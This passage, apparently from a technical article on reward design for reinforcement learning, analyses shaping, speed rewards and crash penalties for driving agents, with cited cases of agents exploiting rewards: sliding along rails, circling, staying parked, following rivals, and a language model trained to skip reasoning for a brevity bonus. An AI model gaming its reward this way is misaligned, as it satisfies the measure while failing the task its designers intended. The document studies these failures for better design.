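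Many designers leave out the γ and reward the plain difference Φ(s′) − Φ(s), which for this potential is 1 per metre gained and −1 per metre lost. A parked car then receives 0 per step, which seems more sensible. But the plain difference equals F plus (1 − γ)Φ(s′), and at γ = 0.99 that extra term penalises the car by 1% of its remaining distance at every step. The penalty starts at about 10 and falls as the car approaches. It may be useful, but it adds an incentive that the original task did not contain.

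### What the potential must be at the end

After the cancellation, the only remaining term that depends on the policy is γ^T Φ(s_T). It vanishes at termination only if the designer sets the potential to 0 in every terminal state, including crashes. If the potential is minus the distance to the goal, it is automatically 0 on arrival, but after a crash halfway it is −500 unless the code overrides it.

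The table shows the discounted shaping reward for four outcomes at 10 m/s and γ = 0.99. The middle column uses the same potential as the left one but incorrectly leaves it unzeroed after a crash. The right column has the same error but uses the distance covered as the potential, so Φ is 0 at the start and 1,000 at the destination.

| Outcome | Minus distance to go, zero at the end | Minus distance to go, not zeroed | Distance covered, not zeroed |
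|---|---|---|---|
| Arrive | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.04 |
| Crash at 500 m | 1,000 | 996.7 | 3.3 |
| Crash at 100 m | 1,000 | 670.6 | 36.6 |
| Stay parked forever | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |

With the potential set to zero, all four outcomes receive the same shaping reward, so only the task reward differs between them. If the task reward is 1 for arrival and 0 for everything else, setting off is worthwhile however likely a crash is, because crashing earns the same as parking.

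In the middle column, a crash halfway scores 3.3 less than parking, while a safe arrival scores only 0.00004 more, all of it from the task reward. The dense reward was meant to help the car learn to drive, but it makes staying parked the better choice unless the chance of a crash halfway is below about 1 in 75,000.

In the right column, the best policy is to drive about 100 m and crash. Driving further before crashing earns less because of discounting, and arriving earns almost nothing. The two potentials differ only by a constant of 1,000, which doesn't affect the ranking of policies if both potentials are set to zero at the end of the episode. Otherwise, the constant determines whether the best policy is to stay still or crash.

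At a training cutoff, by contrast, the potential of the last state keeps its normal value, just as the value estimate does.

The same arithmetic connects potentials with the step penalty. At γ = 0.99, a constant potential of 100 that drops to 0 at termination gives F = 99 − 100 = −1 on every ordinary step. This is why a step penalty and optimistic initial estimates could have the same effect in Koenig and Simmons's work. On the final step, F is −100. A goal reward of 99 brings the total on arrival back to −1, but a crash still gives −100. With an ordinary step penalty, the agent receives only −1 for the crash and no penalties after it, which can make crashing attractive.

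A plain progress reward of 1 per metre has no such correction at the end. At γ = 0.99, the car earns about 100 for arriving, 99.3 for crashing halfway and 0 for staying parked. Under the original task reward, crashing and staying parked both earned 0. The progress reward ranks crashing above staying parked, as did most of the driving rewards that Knox and colleagues could test.

### Shaping in published driving rewards

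According to Gupta and colleagues, designers rarely use potential-based shaping and mostly rely on hand-made terms that may bias the result. Knox and colleagues surveyed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving. They included every paper on the subject that they found at a leading robotics or machine learning conference or journal, plus some from respected venues for driving research. They arbitrarily chose ten of the 19 to examine closely.

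They were confident that 13 of the 19 papers used shaping and considered another two arguable. This took judgement because, when a paper doesn't state its true objective, it's unclear which reward terms measure the outcome and which are hints. In the driving example, a reward per metre is shaping on the delivery route, where the customer cares about arrival, but not in the race, where metres covered are the outcome.

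Eight of the ten papers used reward shaping, with no guarantee that it left the task unchanged. None of the eight separated the shaping from the true reward, and only two acknowledged using shaping. The 13 shaped reward functions encouraged cars to stay near the lane centre, pass other vehicles, keep away from other vehicles, avoid changing lanes or steer straight at all times. Each is reasonable advice for much of a journey, but exceptions are easy to find. For instance, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

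Genuine goals can also conflict. A penalty for fuel use discourages hard acceleration, even when accelerating would avoid a collision. Knox and colleagues argue that a correctly weighted fuel penalty would be tiny compared with the collision penalty, so the agent would burn the fuel. Trading one real goal against another can improve the overall result, but an agent that gives up part of the real objective to collect a shaping reward gains nothing of real value in return.

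The harm from a lane-centre reward can be hard to notice. In one of the surveyed papers, Jaritz and colleagues trained a car in a racing video game. Knox and colleagues quote them as acknowledging that "the car will always try to remain in the track center", which kept it from learning the best racing lines. The car drove competently, but the reward limited its speed, and a designer who had never seen a better lap might not notice.

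A bend in the race version shows roughly how much speed a car loses by keeping to the centre line. Suppose the track turns through a right angle, the centre line has a radius of 20 m, and the tyres can hold a sideways acceleration of 5 m/s². Sideways acceleration is speed squared divided by radius, so a car on the centre line can take the bend at 10 m/s. If the car may use 1.5 m on either side, it can enter wide, cut to the inside and run wide again. This path has a radius of about 29 m, so the car can take it at 12 m/s.

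The wider arc saves about 0.8 s, enough to cover another 8 m of track at 10 m/s, which is worth 8 at a reward of 1 per metre. The manoeuvre takes about 38 steps, so the slower line would earn more reward if the penalty for leaving the centre averaged more than about 0.2 per step.

*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, which studies a walking task, distinguishes direct shaping, which rewards the agent for the current value of Φ at every step, from potential-based shaping, which rewards it for the change in Φ. A direct lane-centre reward penalises the car for as long as it is off-centre. A potential-based reward would penalise the car when it moved away from the centre and restore the lost reward, adjusted for discounting, when it returned. A beginner would still get a hint about where the road is, and an expert could take the racing line with no net penalty.

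Knox and colleagues saw no driving agents that drove in circles to collect reward. They suspect that designers had already removed such blatant loopholes by trial and error. Limited optima like the centred car are more likely to survive that process because the car appears to work.

### Shaping rewards written by language models

Language models can now write reward functions as code, and they make some of the same mistakes. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to write shaping rewards for small grid worlds. In one task, DoorKey-8×8, an agent must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. At the end of training, agents succeeded in 2.3% of episodes with only the sparse task reward and in all episodes with reward functions written by people.

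One of the model's reward functions gave 0.02 for every forward step. The agent learned to walk in circles and reached the goal in only about 5% of episodes. If reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, fifty forward steps give just as much. Wang and colleagues call this reward flooding, where small, continuous rewards overwhelm the signal from completing the task.

Other functions from the same prompt worked well. The average success rate across ten runs was 58.3%, with a standard deviation of 47 percentage points. To find out what caused the spread, Wang and colleagues trained agents on every combination of five reward functions and five random seeds. They attributed 96% of the variation to the reward function, with an uncertainty range of 66% to 100%.

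Their repair measures task success separately from the reward. After a short trial run, a program checks whether the average shaped reward is above 0.5 while the success rate is below 20%. If so, it warns the language model that the agent may be collecting shaping rewards without finishing the task, and the model rewrites the function. With up to three rounds of this feedback, the success rate on DoorKey-8×8 rose to 97.6%.

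The warning may explain only part of the improvement. When the first prompt already described the common failures and fully specified the task's interface, Haiku's initial functions reached 79.2%, and refinement raised this to 94.6%. With ten runs, that difference was not statistically significant. The check also gave false alarms on simulated running tasks that had no yes-or-no measure of success. The program recorded a success rate of 0 in every run, so it issued the warning every time, and the language model removed useful parts of the reward.

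In FourRooms, a navigation task, agents succeeded less often with a human-written shaping reward (17.7%) than with the sparse reward alone (27.2%). If an agent already reaches the goal fairly often, shaping helps less and can still distract it.

Bad shaping can also harm language models trained with reinforcement learning. In *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad (2026) used one language model to write 50 reward functions for training another, a three-billion-parameter model, on school-level word problems. Every run included three base rewards for a correct answer and the right format, and most runs added one of the 50 candidates. With the base rewards alone, accuracy was 43.8%.

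One candidate reward function gave a bonus of 5 for a correct answer with at most 30 words of reasoning, and smaller bonuses for longer correct solutions. The model learned to write almost no reasoning and then give an arbitrary number, and its accuracy fell to 3.0%. Nearly all of its 1,319 test answers were in a readable format, but 1,270 were wrong.

Ahmadi and colleagues argue that the bonus for brevity dominated training before the model could solve the problems. They also blame this failure and two others on strong penalties that did not depend on correctness. That explanation doesn't fit this case, because the bonus went only to correct answers. They report no experiment that isolates the cause.

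The collapse seems to be a failure of learning rather than a wrong ranking by the reward, because the collapsed model did worse on the reward it was trained to maximise. The base rewards are 3 for an exact answer and −1.5 for a wrong one. Leaving aside format and part marks for near misses, a model that is right 43.8% of the time averages at least 0.47, while one that is right 3.0% of the time averages −1.2 even with the full brevity bonus for every correct answer. Training may have pushed the model towards short answers while they still earned rewards on some easy problems, then left it with too few correct answers to recover. At 3.0% accuracy, 89% of groups of four answers would contain no correct one.

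Another of the failed rewards does rank behaviors wrongly. It gave 3 points if the reasoning was between 100 and 400 characters long and −1 otherwise, whether or not the answer was correct. Accuracy was 9.4%. Staying within the length limits was worth 4 points, and a correct answer rather than a wrong one was worth 4.5. Writing more than 400 characters therefore increased the expected reward only if it raised the chance of a correct answer by more than 4 / 4.5, or 89 percentage points. On most problems, cutting the working short gave a higher expected reward.

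A reward for the form of the reasoning can also help. The best single candidate gave a reward of up to 3 for writing at least three lines of reasoning, without checking the answer, and accuracy rose to 64.9%. The reward ignores blank lines, but an agent could still exploit it by writing filler, so Ahmadi and colleagues examined what the trained model wrote. Correct answers averaged 6.5 lines of reasoning and incorrect ones 5.5, and a larger share of the lines in correct answers contained arithmetic. This suggests the model wasn't simply padding its reasoning, but doesn't rule out subtler tricks. The 64.9% is probably slightly too high, because they chose the best of 50 candidates by their scores on the same test questions.

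## Rewarding speed alone

A designer can make a driving reward dense by setting the reward at each step equal to the car's current speed, which is simple to compute. A speed-only reward has no crash penalty and no term for the car's position on the road. Whether it makes the car drive as fast as possible depends on how the episode ends and on the discount factor.

### Speed adds up to distance

Speed multiplied by time is distance. If the reward at each step is the speed in m/s times the step length of 0.1 s, the car earns 1 for every metre it drives. On the 1,000 m delivery route, the totals without discounting are:

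- 10 m/s: 1 per step × 1,000 steps = 1,000
- 20 m/s: 2 per step × 500 steps = 1,000

A car that drives at 1 m/s also earns 1,000, after 10,000 steps. A reward for speed therefore gives the car no incentive to drive fast on a fixed route. Something else in the task has to provide that incentive.

A time limit is one source of the incentive to drive fast. In the race, both drivers have 50 s, so the careful driver earns 500 and the fast driver earns 1,000 if it doesn't crash. A circuit has a similar effect because the road never runs out. A car lapping it earns 20 per second at 20 m/s and 10 per second at 10 m/s for as long as it keeps driving.

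A discount factor creates the same pressure even on a route that ends, because the faster car collects its reward sooner. At γ = 0.99, the discounted reward for the delivery is 199 at 20 m/s and 100 at 10 m/s.

The reward can also grow faster than speed. If the designer rewards the square of the speed, again times the step length, the delivery earns 10,000 at 10 m/s and 20,000 at 20 m/s. In general, a reward of vⁿ per second over a distance D adds up to

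vⁿ × D/v = D × vⁿ⁻¹

When n = 1, speed cancels out. The faster car earns more when n is above 1, and the slower car earns more when n is below 1. A survival bonus is the case n = 0, which is why it gave the slow delivery car twice as much as the fast one.

### Lost distance is the only deterrent

With a 40% risk of a crash, the fast driver in the race averaged 800 at 1 point per metre. For any crash probability q, its expected return is

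(1 − q) × 1,000 + q × 500 = 1,000 − 500q

The careful driver earns 500, so the fast driver earns more on average at every crash probability q below 1. At q = 0.9, the fast driver wrecks the car in nine races out of ten and still averages 550.

A crash matters under this reward only because the car earns nothing afterwards. This is a weak deterrent because the fast driver covers 500 m in the first 25 s, so by the time of an average crash it has already earned as much as the careful driver earns in the whole race. Earlier crashes would reduce its reward more. If they happened a quarter of the way through on average, the fast driver would earn more than the careful driver on average only for q below two thirds.

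The deterrent also weakens as the race goes on, since the fast driver loses only 20 points by crashing one second before the end. It is weak for beginners too, because a car that is likely to crash within a few seconds anyway has little future reward to lose. In many racing games, a car that hits a wall can keep going, so it loses only the time it takes to get back up to speed.

On the delivery route, the same deterrent is strong enough if there is no discounting. Driving at 20 m/s earns nothing extra there, so any risk of a crash makes the careful driver better. Discounting changes this, as the returns at 1 point per metre show:

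| Discount factor | Careful driver arrives | Fast driver arrives | Fast driver crashes at 500 m | Fast driver does better if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (none) | 1,000 | 1,000 | 500 | never |
| 0.999 | 632 | 787 | 443 | q is below 0.45 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 199 | 184 | always |

At γ = 0.99, a fast car that is certain to crash halfway earns almost twice as much reward as a careful car that arrives. A designer who thinks of the discount factor as a technical setting of the learning method may not expect it to determine whether reckless driving earns more than careful driving.

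### Cars trained on speed

Jaritz, de Charette and colleagues (2018), in *End-to-End Race Driving with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a car in a realistic rally game using only camera images and its speed. They started from a reward that Mnih and colleagues had used in an earlier racing simulator:

R = v cos α

Here v is the car's speed and α is the angle between its heading and the road, so the product is its speed along the road. The car learned to slide along the guard rail. Because the rail runs parallel to the road, a car sliding along it has α close to 0, and the cosine barely reduces its reward.

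Jaritz and colleagues compared this reward with three others that also penalised the car's distance, d, from the middle of the road. The first was v(cos α − d). The second applied the penalty only once the car had left the road, and the third increased it smoothly towards the road's edge. They trained the same network with each reward on one track. With speed alone, the car averaged 106.3 km/h and hit something 9.2 times per kilometre. With the first distance penalty, it averaged 91.4 km/h and had 2.3 hits per kilometre. All three penalties reduced the hits and sped up learning. The second worked least well of the three. Jaritz and colleagues think this is probably because it is constant across the road, which gives the learning method less guidance.

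None of these rewards penalised collisions directly. In a longer training run on three tracks with the distance penalty, hits still became rarer because each one slowed the car, but the trained car had 5.44 hits per kilometre. Jaritz and colleagues considered this pursuit of speed suitable for a racing game but "dangerous for 'normal driving'".

With the distance penalty, the car earns more by stopping when d is larger than cos α, because the reward for moving forward is then negative. In training, a run ended when the car stopped making progress, which limited the time it could spend stopped.

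Asperti and Del Brutto (2022) deliberately chose speed as the reward in *MicroRacer*, a simple racing environment for teaching reinforcement learning, with a new random track in every episode. At each step, the agent receives a reward equal to the car's speed. Leaving the track or driving too slowly brings a negative reward and ends the episode. The rule against slow driving keeps the car from parking to avoid the penalty. Asperti and Del Brutto argue that rewards for staying near the midline or away from the borders would bias students' agents towards inferior strategies. This is a good argument for a race, where the aim is to cover distance, but on a public road a crash is much worse than losing the distance the car would otherwise have driven.

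In *Learning to Drive in a Day*, Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018) used a speed reward to train a real car. The car, a small two-seat electric vehicle fitted with a camera, learned to follow a lane on a 250 m stretch of private road. The reward was forward speed, and the episode ended when the safety driver took over. Without discounting, the return is therefore the distance the car travels before the driver intervenes.

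The best agent, which used a compressed version of the camera image, drove the whole road without an intervention after 11 training episodes. Those episodes took 15 minutes and covered 195.5 m. An agent that learned from the raw image needed 35 episodes and still required one intervention in the test. Driving straight ahead at a constant speed required 11 interventions.

A speed reward was safer in this experiment than it would be in a race because the safety driver stepped in before a mistake became a crash. The episode also ended if the car exceeded 10 km/h, so the car could not earn more reward by speeding. The discount factor was only 0.9, at which a reward 22 steps ahead counts for less than a tenth of its value. This low discount factor may have been enough because bad steering soon takes a car out of its lane, but it would give an agent little incentive to brake for a distant hazard.

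Kendall and colleagues also note that an agent that earns reward until someone intervenes may avoid difficult manoeuvres, such as turning right across traffic in Britain. They add that the reward doesn't include a destination, and that the training signal weakens as the car improves, because interventions become rare.

### Counting only speed along the route

A reward for speed alone does not depend on direction, so a car that circles a car park at 20 m/s receives as much as one that drives towards its destination at the same speed. The reward v cos α, where v is the car's speed and α is the angle between its direction of travel and the road, prevents this. A car travelling at 60° to the road receives a reward of half its speed, and a car going the wrong way receives a negative reward.

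But speed along the lane, summed over time, still gives the length of the path the car takes. In the earlier right-angle bend, whose centre line has a radius of 20 m, a car 1.5 m outside the centre line drives 33.8 m, and a car 1.5 m inside it drives 29.1 m. With lane-direction speed as the reward and no discounting, the car gets more total reward by driving on the outside of the bend.

A progress reward measures how far the car's position, projected onto the centre line, has advanced. Both cars then earn 31.4 for the bend, and at equal speeds the inside car earns it sooner. *Expert Human-Level Driving in Gran Turismo Sport Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) cites favouring shorter paths through corners as an advantage of this measure.

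*RACER* (2024) uses a version that does not need a map of the centre line. Its agent drives a small remote-controlled car around a course marked by a few checkpoints, and the reward is the part of the car's velocity that points towards the next checkpoint. The straight line to a checkpoint may pass through a wall or leave the road, so the designer has to place checkpoints close enough together around bends to prevent this.

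A car can exploit a progress reward by taking short cuts. Suppose two straights run side by side, 20 m apart, and meet at a hairpin 200 m further on. A car that crosses the grass between them gains about 400 m of progress for 20 m of driving. A progress reward also penalizes crashes no more than a speed reward does. Both add up to distance, so the fast driver in the race still earns 1,000 − 500q.

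### Walls, short cuts and rivals in Gran Turismo

Researchers at Sony have worked on these problems in the Gran Turismo racing games. In *Super-Human Performance in Gran Turismo Sport Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Fuchs, Song and colleagues (2020) aimed for the fastest possible lap. Lap time is a sparse signal, so they rewarded progress along the centre line instead. With a high enough discount factor, maximising progress comes close to minimising lap time. A lower discount factor makes the signal less noisy but gives the agent less reason to brake, because braking slows progress at first and helps only later.

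When Fuchs and colleagues rewarded only progress, their agents did not brake for sharp curves and ground along the walls instead. With a fixed penalty for touching a wall, the agents either ignored it or braked fully and stood still to avoid any contact, depending on the size of the penalty. The researchers then made the penalty proportional to the square of the car's speed for as long as the car touched the wall.

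The formula for vⁿ helps explain why the form of the penalty matters. If the penalty is a fixed amount per step of contact, scraping along 30 m of wall brings half the penalty at 20 m/s that it does at 10 m/s, because it takes half as long. If the penalty is proportional to speed squared, the same scrape brings twice the penalty at 20 m/s. Slow scrapes then bring only a small penalty, so an agent early in training can make mistakes without learning to stay parked. *A Super-human Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Autonomous Racing in Gran Turismo* (2024) describes a penalty equal to contact time multiplied by speed, which is the length of wall scraped, so the same scrape brings the same penalty at any speed.

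With the speed-squared penalty, Fuchs and colleagues' agent beat the fastest human lap in all three car and track combinations they tested. In one of them it took 1:15.913, compared with 1:16.062 for the best of 52,303 human players. The designer must still choose the penalty's weight, and how large a crash penalty needs to be is a separate calculation.

A later agent, GT Sophy, also had to race against other cars. Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning*, gave it a progress reward and penalties for leaving the track, hitting walls and losing traction. It learned to get round the track within a few hours, and within a day or two it was faster than 95% of the human players in the paper's data.

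The penalty for leaving the track was meant to stop short cuts. According to Sony AI's *Training the World's Fastest Gran Turismo Racer* (2022), an agent trained without it on the Circuit de la Sarthe cut corners and drove faster laps, but the game would have added a 28 s penalty. At Lago Maggiore, Wurman and colleagues found that removing the penalty raised the agent's average lap time from 114.47 to 115.07 s and cut the share of laps that stayed within the track limits from 98% to 90%. On some tracks, a penalty for breaking the rules can therefore also help an agent find a faster line.

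Rewarding progress wasn't enough to make the agent try to win. The agent learned to follow fast opponents, earning large rewards without risking a collision that could end its run. Wurman and colleagues therefore added a reward for gaining ground on nearby opponents and an equal penalty for losing it. Because gains and losses cancel out, the agent can't earn extra by dropping back and overtaking again.

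Encouraging the agent to overtake made contact with other cars a bigger problem. Human race stewards judge who is to blame for a collision, and Wurman and colleagues tried to build such judgements into the penalties. As they modelled blame more closely, stewards and test drivers found the agents much too aggressive. For the final races, the researchers penalised the agent for every collision, whoever was at fault, and added further penalties for contact that was probably unacceptable. Removing parts of these penalties made the agent noticeably more aggressive. The choice of training opponents also mattered, as an agent with the full penalties still became too aggressive when it trained only against the game's built-in drivers.

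### Speed caps and target speeds

For ordinary driving, a designer can stop increasing the reward above a certain speed. Suppose the reward equals the car's speed up to 10 m/s and stays at 10 above that. In the race, the careful driver still earns 500, but the fast driver's expected return falls to 500 − 250q, so the fast driver does worse if there is any risk of a crash. On the delivery route without discounting, driving at 20 m/s earns 500 and driving at 10 m/s earns 1,000.

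Below the cap, total reward still equals distance traveled. A delivery at 5 m/s also earns 1,000, so the car has no reason to reach the limit unless the task has a deadline or a discount factor. A single cap also can't suit every stretch of road. If 10 m/s is too fast for an icy bend, the only deterrent is the distance the car would lose by crashing.

Another option is to reward the car for matching a target speed. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Light-Loco-Parkour*, use this method for a 90 cm humanoid robot that walks, climbs and vaults over obstacles. An operator commands a velocity, and the robot's main tracking reward is

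exp(−e² / σ²)

where e is the difference between the actual and commanded velocity, and σ sets how quickly the reward falls as the difference grows. A perfect match earns 1, and moving too fast earns as little as moving too slowly by the same amount.

On a fixed route without discounting, this reward slightly favours driving below the target speed, because a slower trip has more steps on which to earn it. With a target of 10 m/s and σ = 5 m/s, the delivery earns 1,000 at the target speed and 1,075 at 8.5 m/s. With discounting at γ = 0.99, the target speed earns more.

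Chen and colleagues found that on the hardest terrain, such as stepping stones and narrow beams, a robot learning from scratch tended to stop in front of the obstacle to avoid falling. With the exponential reward alone, it never crossed. This may be partly because the reward is almost flat far from the commanded speed. If σ is half the commanded speed, a robot earns 0.02 for standing still and 0.14 for moving at 30% of the commanded speed, which is a small gain for risking a fall.

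Other teams often add a reward for reaching a position beyond the obstacle, but this robot cannot track its overall position. Chen and colleagues instead added a bonus whenever the robot's forward speed was between 0.3 and 1.5 times the commanded speed. The tracking reward has a weight of 2 and the bonus 1.5. In the same example, moving at 30% of the commanded speed now earns 1.78 per step instead of 0.28, and standing still earns 0.04. The robot can therefore slow down to climb without losing most of its reward. The bonus is the same anywhere in that range, so only the tracking reward encourages the robot to return to full speed afterwards.

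Neither a cap nor a target speed restricts how abruptly the agent changes speed, which passengers would notice.

### A two-stage reward for a drone

A drone flying among trees needs to move fast in the open and slowly in tight spaces, so no single target speed suits the whole flight. In *Learning Speed Adaptation for Flight in Clutter*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2024) used a conventional planner to choose the path and trained an agent to set the planner's speed limit. Because the planner heads for the destination, the agent can't collect speed rewards by flying in circles.

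The intended reward was proportional to speed, with a penalty for crashes and emergency stops that grew with the square of the speed. It also included smaller penalties for changing the speed limit abruptly and for straying from the planned path. But failures were rare and partly random, so the agent struggled to learn from the penalty for them. A reward for keeping away from obstacles wouldn't have helped much, because the planner decided how close the drone flew to them.

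Zhao and colleagues therefore trained the agent in two stages. In the first, a handmade formula estimated the danger from the number, size and distance of nearby obstacles. The agent earned more for flying slowly when the estimate was high and more for flying fast when it was low. In the second stage, they removed this guidance and rewarded speed everywhere. The crash penalty applied in both stages.

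Each version made 50 simulated flights through an obstacle course it had not seen in training. The agent trained in both stages completed the course about as often as a drone with a constant limit of 1.5 m/s, the slowest limit tested, but flew considerably faster. Training with only the first stage brought no such improvement over constant limits, and one of those agents accelerated at a blind corner. Training with only the second stage also gave worse results. The handmade reward helped teach the agent when to slow down, but it was a poor final objective.

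Unlike potential-based shaping, this method doesn't guarantee that the guidance has no lasting effect on the agent's behavior. The second stage restores the intended reward, but the agent begins it with habits learned in the first. Zhao and colleagues also froze the part of the network that interprets the obstacle map, so if training had left that part unable to detect something, the second stage could not correct it. They caution that the method may not work for agents that control something other than a speed limit.

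## Crash penalties that are too small

Under a speed or progress reward, a car that crashes loses only the reward for the distance it would otherwise have covered. Designers often try to fix this by adding a penalty for the crash itself. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), which covers work in the CARLA simulator, lists collision penalties among the most common reward terms. But a penalty changes which policy is best only if it is large enough, and many published penalties are far too small.

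### How large the penalty has to be

Suppose the race pays 1 per metre and a crash costs P. The fast driver, who crashes with probability q, then has an expected return of

(1 − q) × 1,000 + q × (500 − P) = 1,000 − 500q − qP

The careful driver earns 500, so fast driving still pays while

P < 500(1 − q)/q

With P = 100 and q = 0.5, the fast driver averages 700, although it crashes in half of its races. The table shows the penalty at which the two drivers tie, with and without discounting.

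| Crash probability q | Penalty needed, no discounting | Penalty needed, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 500 | about 2,250 |
| 0.2 | 2,000 | about 5,900 |
| 0.01 | 49,500 | about 120,000 |

A fast driver that crashes less often needs a larger penalty to slow it down. A penalty of 1,000 deters a driver that crashes in half its races but not one that crashes in a fifth of them. Risking a crash for an extra 500 m raises the expected reward only if the crash risk is below 500/(500 + P), where P is the penalty.

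A real agent can also choose speeds between 10 and 20 m/s. Suppose the crash probability grows with the square of the speed above 10 m/s and reaches 0.2 at 20 m/s. With P = 2,000, the fast and careful drivers both average 500, but a car at 15 m/s crashes in 5% of races and averages 631. A penalty just large enough to rule out the fast driver can still leave the best policy with a crash rate the designer would not accept.

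Discounting raises the thresholds because it shrinks distant penalties. At γ = 0.99, a crash 5 s ahead counts at 61% of its full value and one 25 s ahead at only 8%. The discounted penalty grows as the crash gets closer, so the incentive to brake for an obstacle one second away is still strong. But by then, a car that entered a bend too fast may be unable to stop.

If the reward function also subtracts a penalty at every step, a crash that ends the episode lets the car avoid the remaining step penalties, so P has to outweigh those too. *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026), a study of a simulated robot arm that reaches around pillars, reports that a policy without the study's added safety term collapsed to a 100% collision rate when collisions ended the episode.

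### Indifference points

Few designers can say how many metres of progress a crash is worth, but many can say how much risk is acceptable. Knox and colleagues connect the two through the indifference point, the probability of success p at which setting off and staying parked have the same expected return:

parked = p × arrival + (1 − p) × crash

In their toy example, the returns are −10 for a crash, −5 for staying parked and 10 for arriving. Setting off and staying parked have the same expected return when the probability of arriving is p = 0.25, so a driver that arrives on more than one trip in four does better by setting off. At p = 0.25, there are three crashes for every successful trip. If the route is 1 km long and crashes happen halfway, the car drives 0.83 km per collision, made up of 0.33 km on successful trips and 0.5 km before the crash.

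Rearranging the equation gives the number of successful trips per crash:

p/(1 − p) = (parked − crash) / (arrival − parked)

For the delivery car, with a reward of 1 per metre, no discounting and a crash penalty of P, the returns are 0 for staying parked, 1,000 for arriving and 500 − P for crashing halfway. The formula gives a break-even rate of (P − 500)/1,000 successful trips per crash. Each successful trip covers 1 km and each crash adds half a kilometre, so the break-even distance is P/1,000 km per crash. The penalty therefore equals the number of metres the car must average between crashes for driving to return as much as parking. If P is below 500, even a certain crash halfway returns more than parking.

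This makes it easy to compare a penalty with human driving. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) cites one police-reported crash per 800,000 km across the United States and one per 24,800 km in harder conditions such as San Francisco. For the delivery car, those rates correspond to penalties of 800 million and 24.8 million.

### What published reward functions charge

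Knox and colleagues could test nine reward functions. Seven of them rank a crash above staying parked, and those seven have no indifference point. The table covers four of the seven, using the rewards, speeds and route lengths in the paper's appendix. Its last column shows how large the crash penalty would have to be for crashing and staying parked to score the same.

| Task | Reward per step for good driving | Crash penalty | Driving time that earns the penalty back | Penalty needed for a tie |
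|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway driving | 1 at 80 km/h | 10 | 0.33 s | 677 |
| A roundabout | 4.9 at 18 km/h | 10 | 0.20 s | 662 |
| Town driving with turn commands | 60 at 60 km/h | 100 | 0.17 s | 17,000 |
| Town driving with traffic lights | 1 at the target speed | 1 | 0.10 s | 575 |

The highway figures assume 30 steps per second because the highway paper's first author did not know the step length. Knox and colleagues print a return of 673.9 for the highway crash, but their terms add up to 667.1, which is still far higher than the return for parking. Under the turn-command reward, the penalty for a second in the oncoming lane is 1,000, ten times the penalty for hitting another vehicle. The original CARLA reward has the smallest crash penalty, equal to the reward for 0.02 mm of progress.

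The other two reward functions do rank parking above a crash. One of them, for crossing an intersection, gives −0.01 per step, −10 for a collision and +1 for getting across. Knox and colleagues estimate returns of −10.1 for a crash, −1 for waiting until the 20 s limit and 0.8 for success. The indifference point, the success rate at which trying to cross and waiting have the same expected return, is 0.835, or about five successful crossings per crash. The paper also had a version with a 60 s limit. If a successful crossing still took 4 s there, waiting would return −3 instead of −1, and the indifference point would fall to 0.65. The longer limit would make riskier driving worthwhile even with the same crash penalty.

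The other, LeTS-Drive, is for driving through crowds. Its reward function subtracts 0.1 per step, another 0.1 whenever the car accelerates or brakes, and 1,000 × (v² + 0.5) for a collision at v m/s. The crash return printed in Knox and colleagues' appendix, −515.71, omits the v² term. Including it at the average speed of 1.35 m/s gives about −2,342, which yields the indifference point they report, 0.962, and their figure of 1.02 km per collision.

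For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated how often a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17 crashes. They multiplied the crash rate for that age group by 37, an estimate of the added risk at a blood alcohol level of 0.08% or more. The result is roughly one crash per 2,000 km, which for the delivery car would correspond to a crash penalty of about 2 million. Even under LeTS-Drive, the most cautious of the nine reward functions, a car that crashes 2,000 times as often as this driver would earn as much reward by driving as by staying parked.

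### Why a small penalty sometimes works

An indifference point shows how much risk a reward function makes worthwhile, not how often a trained car will crash. If the car can reach its destination just as quickly without hitting anything, even a tiny penalty makes the safe route better.

Cornelisse and colleagues trained simulated cars on thousands of nine-second scenes recorded from real traffic. A car earned 1 for reaching its goal and lost 0.75 each time it hit another car or went off the road. The scene continued after a collision, so without discounting, a car that collided once and still reached its goal earned 0.25, more than a car that never moved. After a billion training steps, they tested the cars on 10,000 new scenes. On average, 99.8% of the cars in a scene reached their goals, 0.44% collided and 0.31% left the road.

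Each goal was the place where a human driver had ended up nine seconds later, and the humans had almost never collided on the way. The simulated cars therefore had to give up very little to drive safely. They still crashed about once every 30 minutes, which Cornelisse and colleagues acknowledge is far worse than human driving.

Other reward terms can partly replace a crash penalty. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) tests a driving agent whose shaping reward draws on a model that interprets images and text. With the collision penalty set to zero, the agent had the lowest rate of "extreme collisions" among the methods compared, although two other methods matched or beat it at navigation.

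### Penalties that keep the car parked

If driving safely does reduce the car's other rewards, the designer needs a large crash penalty, but this can make an untrained car stay parked and get no practice. With a penalty of P = 2 million, the delivery car has to complete about 2,000 trips per crash before driving earns more reward than parking.

Cornelisse and colleagues describe how training gets into this state. A car that acts at random is much more likely to hit a road edge than to reach its goal, so most of the feedback it receives is negative. The value estimates become too low, and training makes the actions that preceded the penalties, such as accelerating, less likely. The car learns to stay on the road by not moving. This can happen even with a modest penalty. In their settings, with γ = 0.99, the reward for a goal nine seconds away is discounted to about 0.40 at the start, while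 a collision in the first second incurs nearly the full penalty of 0.75.

Cornelisse and colleagues suggest rewarding random behaviour enough that the cars reach some goals early in training. Another option is to remove crashed cars from the scene without any penalty. A car that crashes then loses only the goal reward it might have earned, and early failures all return 0 instead of lowering the estimates. They expect this to work because their maps are small enough for cars to reach some goals by accident. On the 1,000 m delivery route, removing the penalty would make rewards sparse again, and a crash would score no worse than staying parked.

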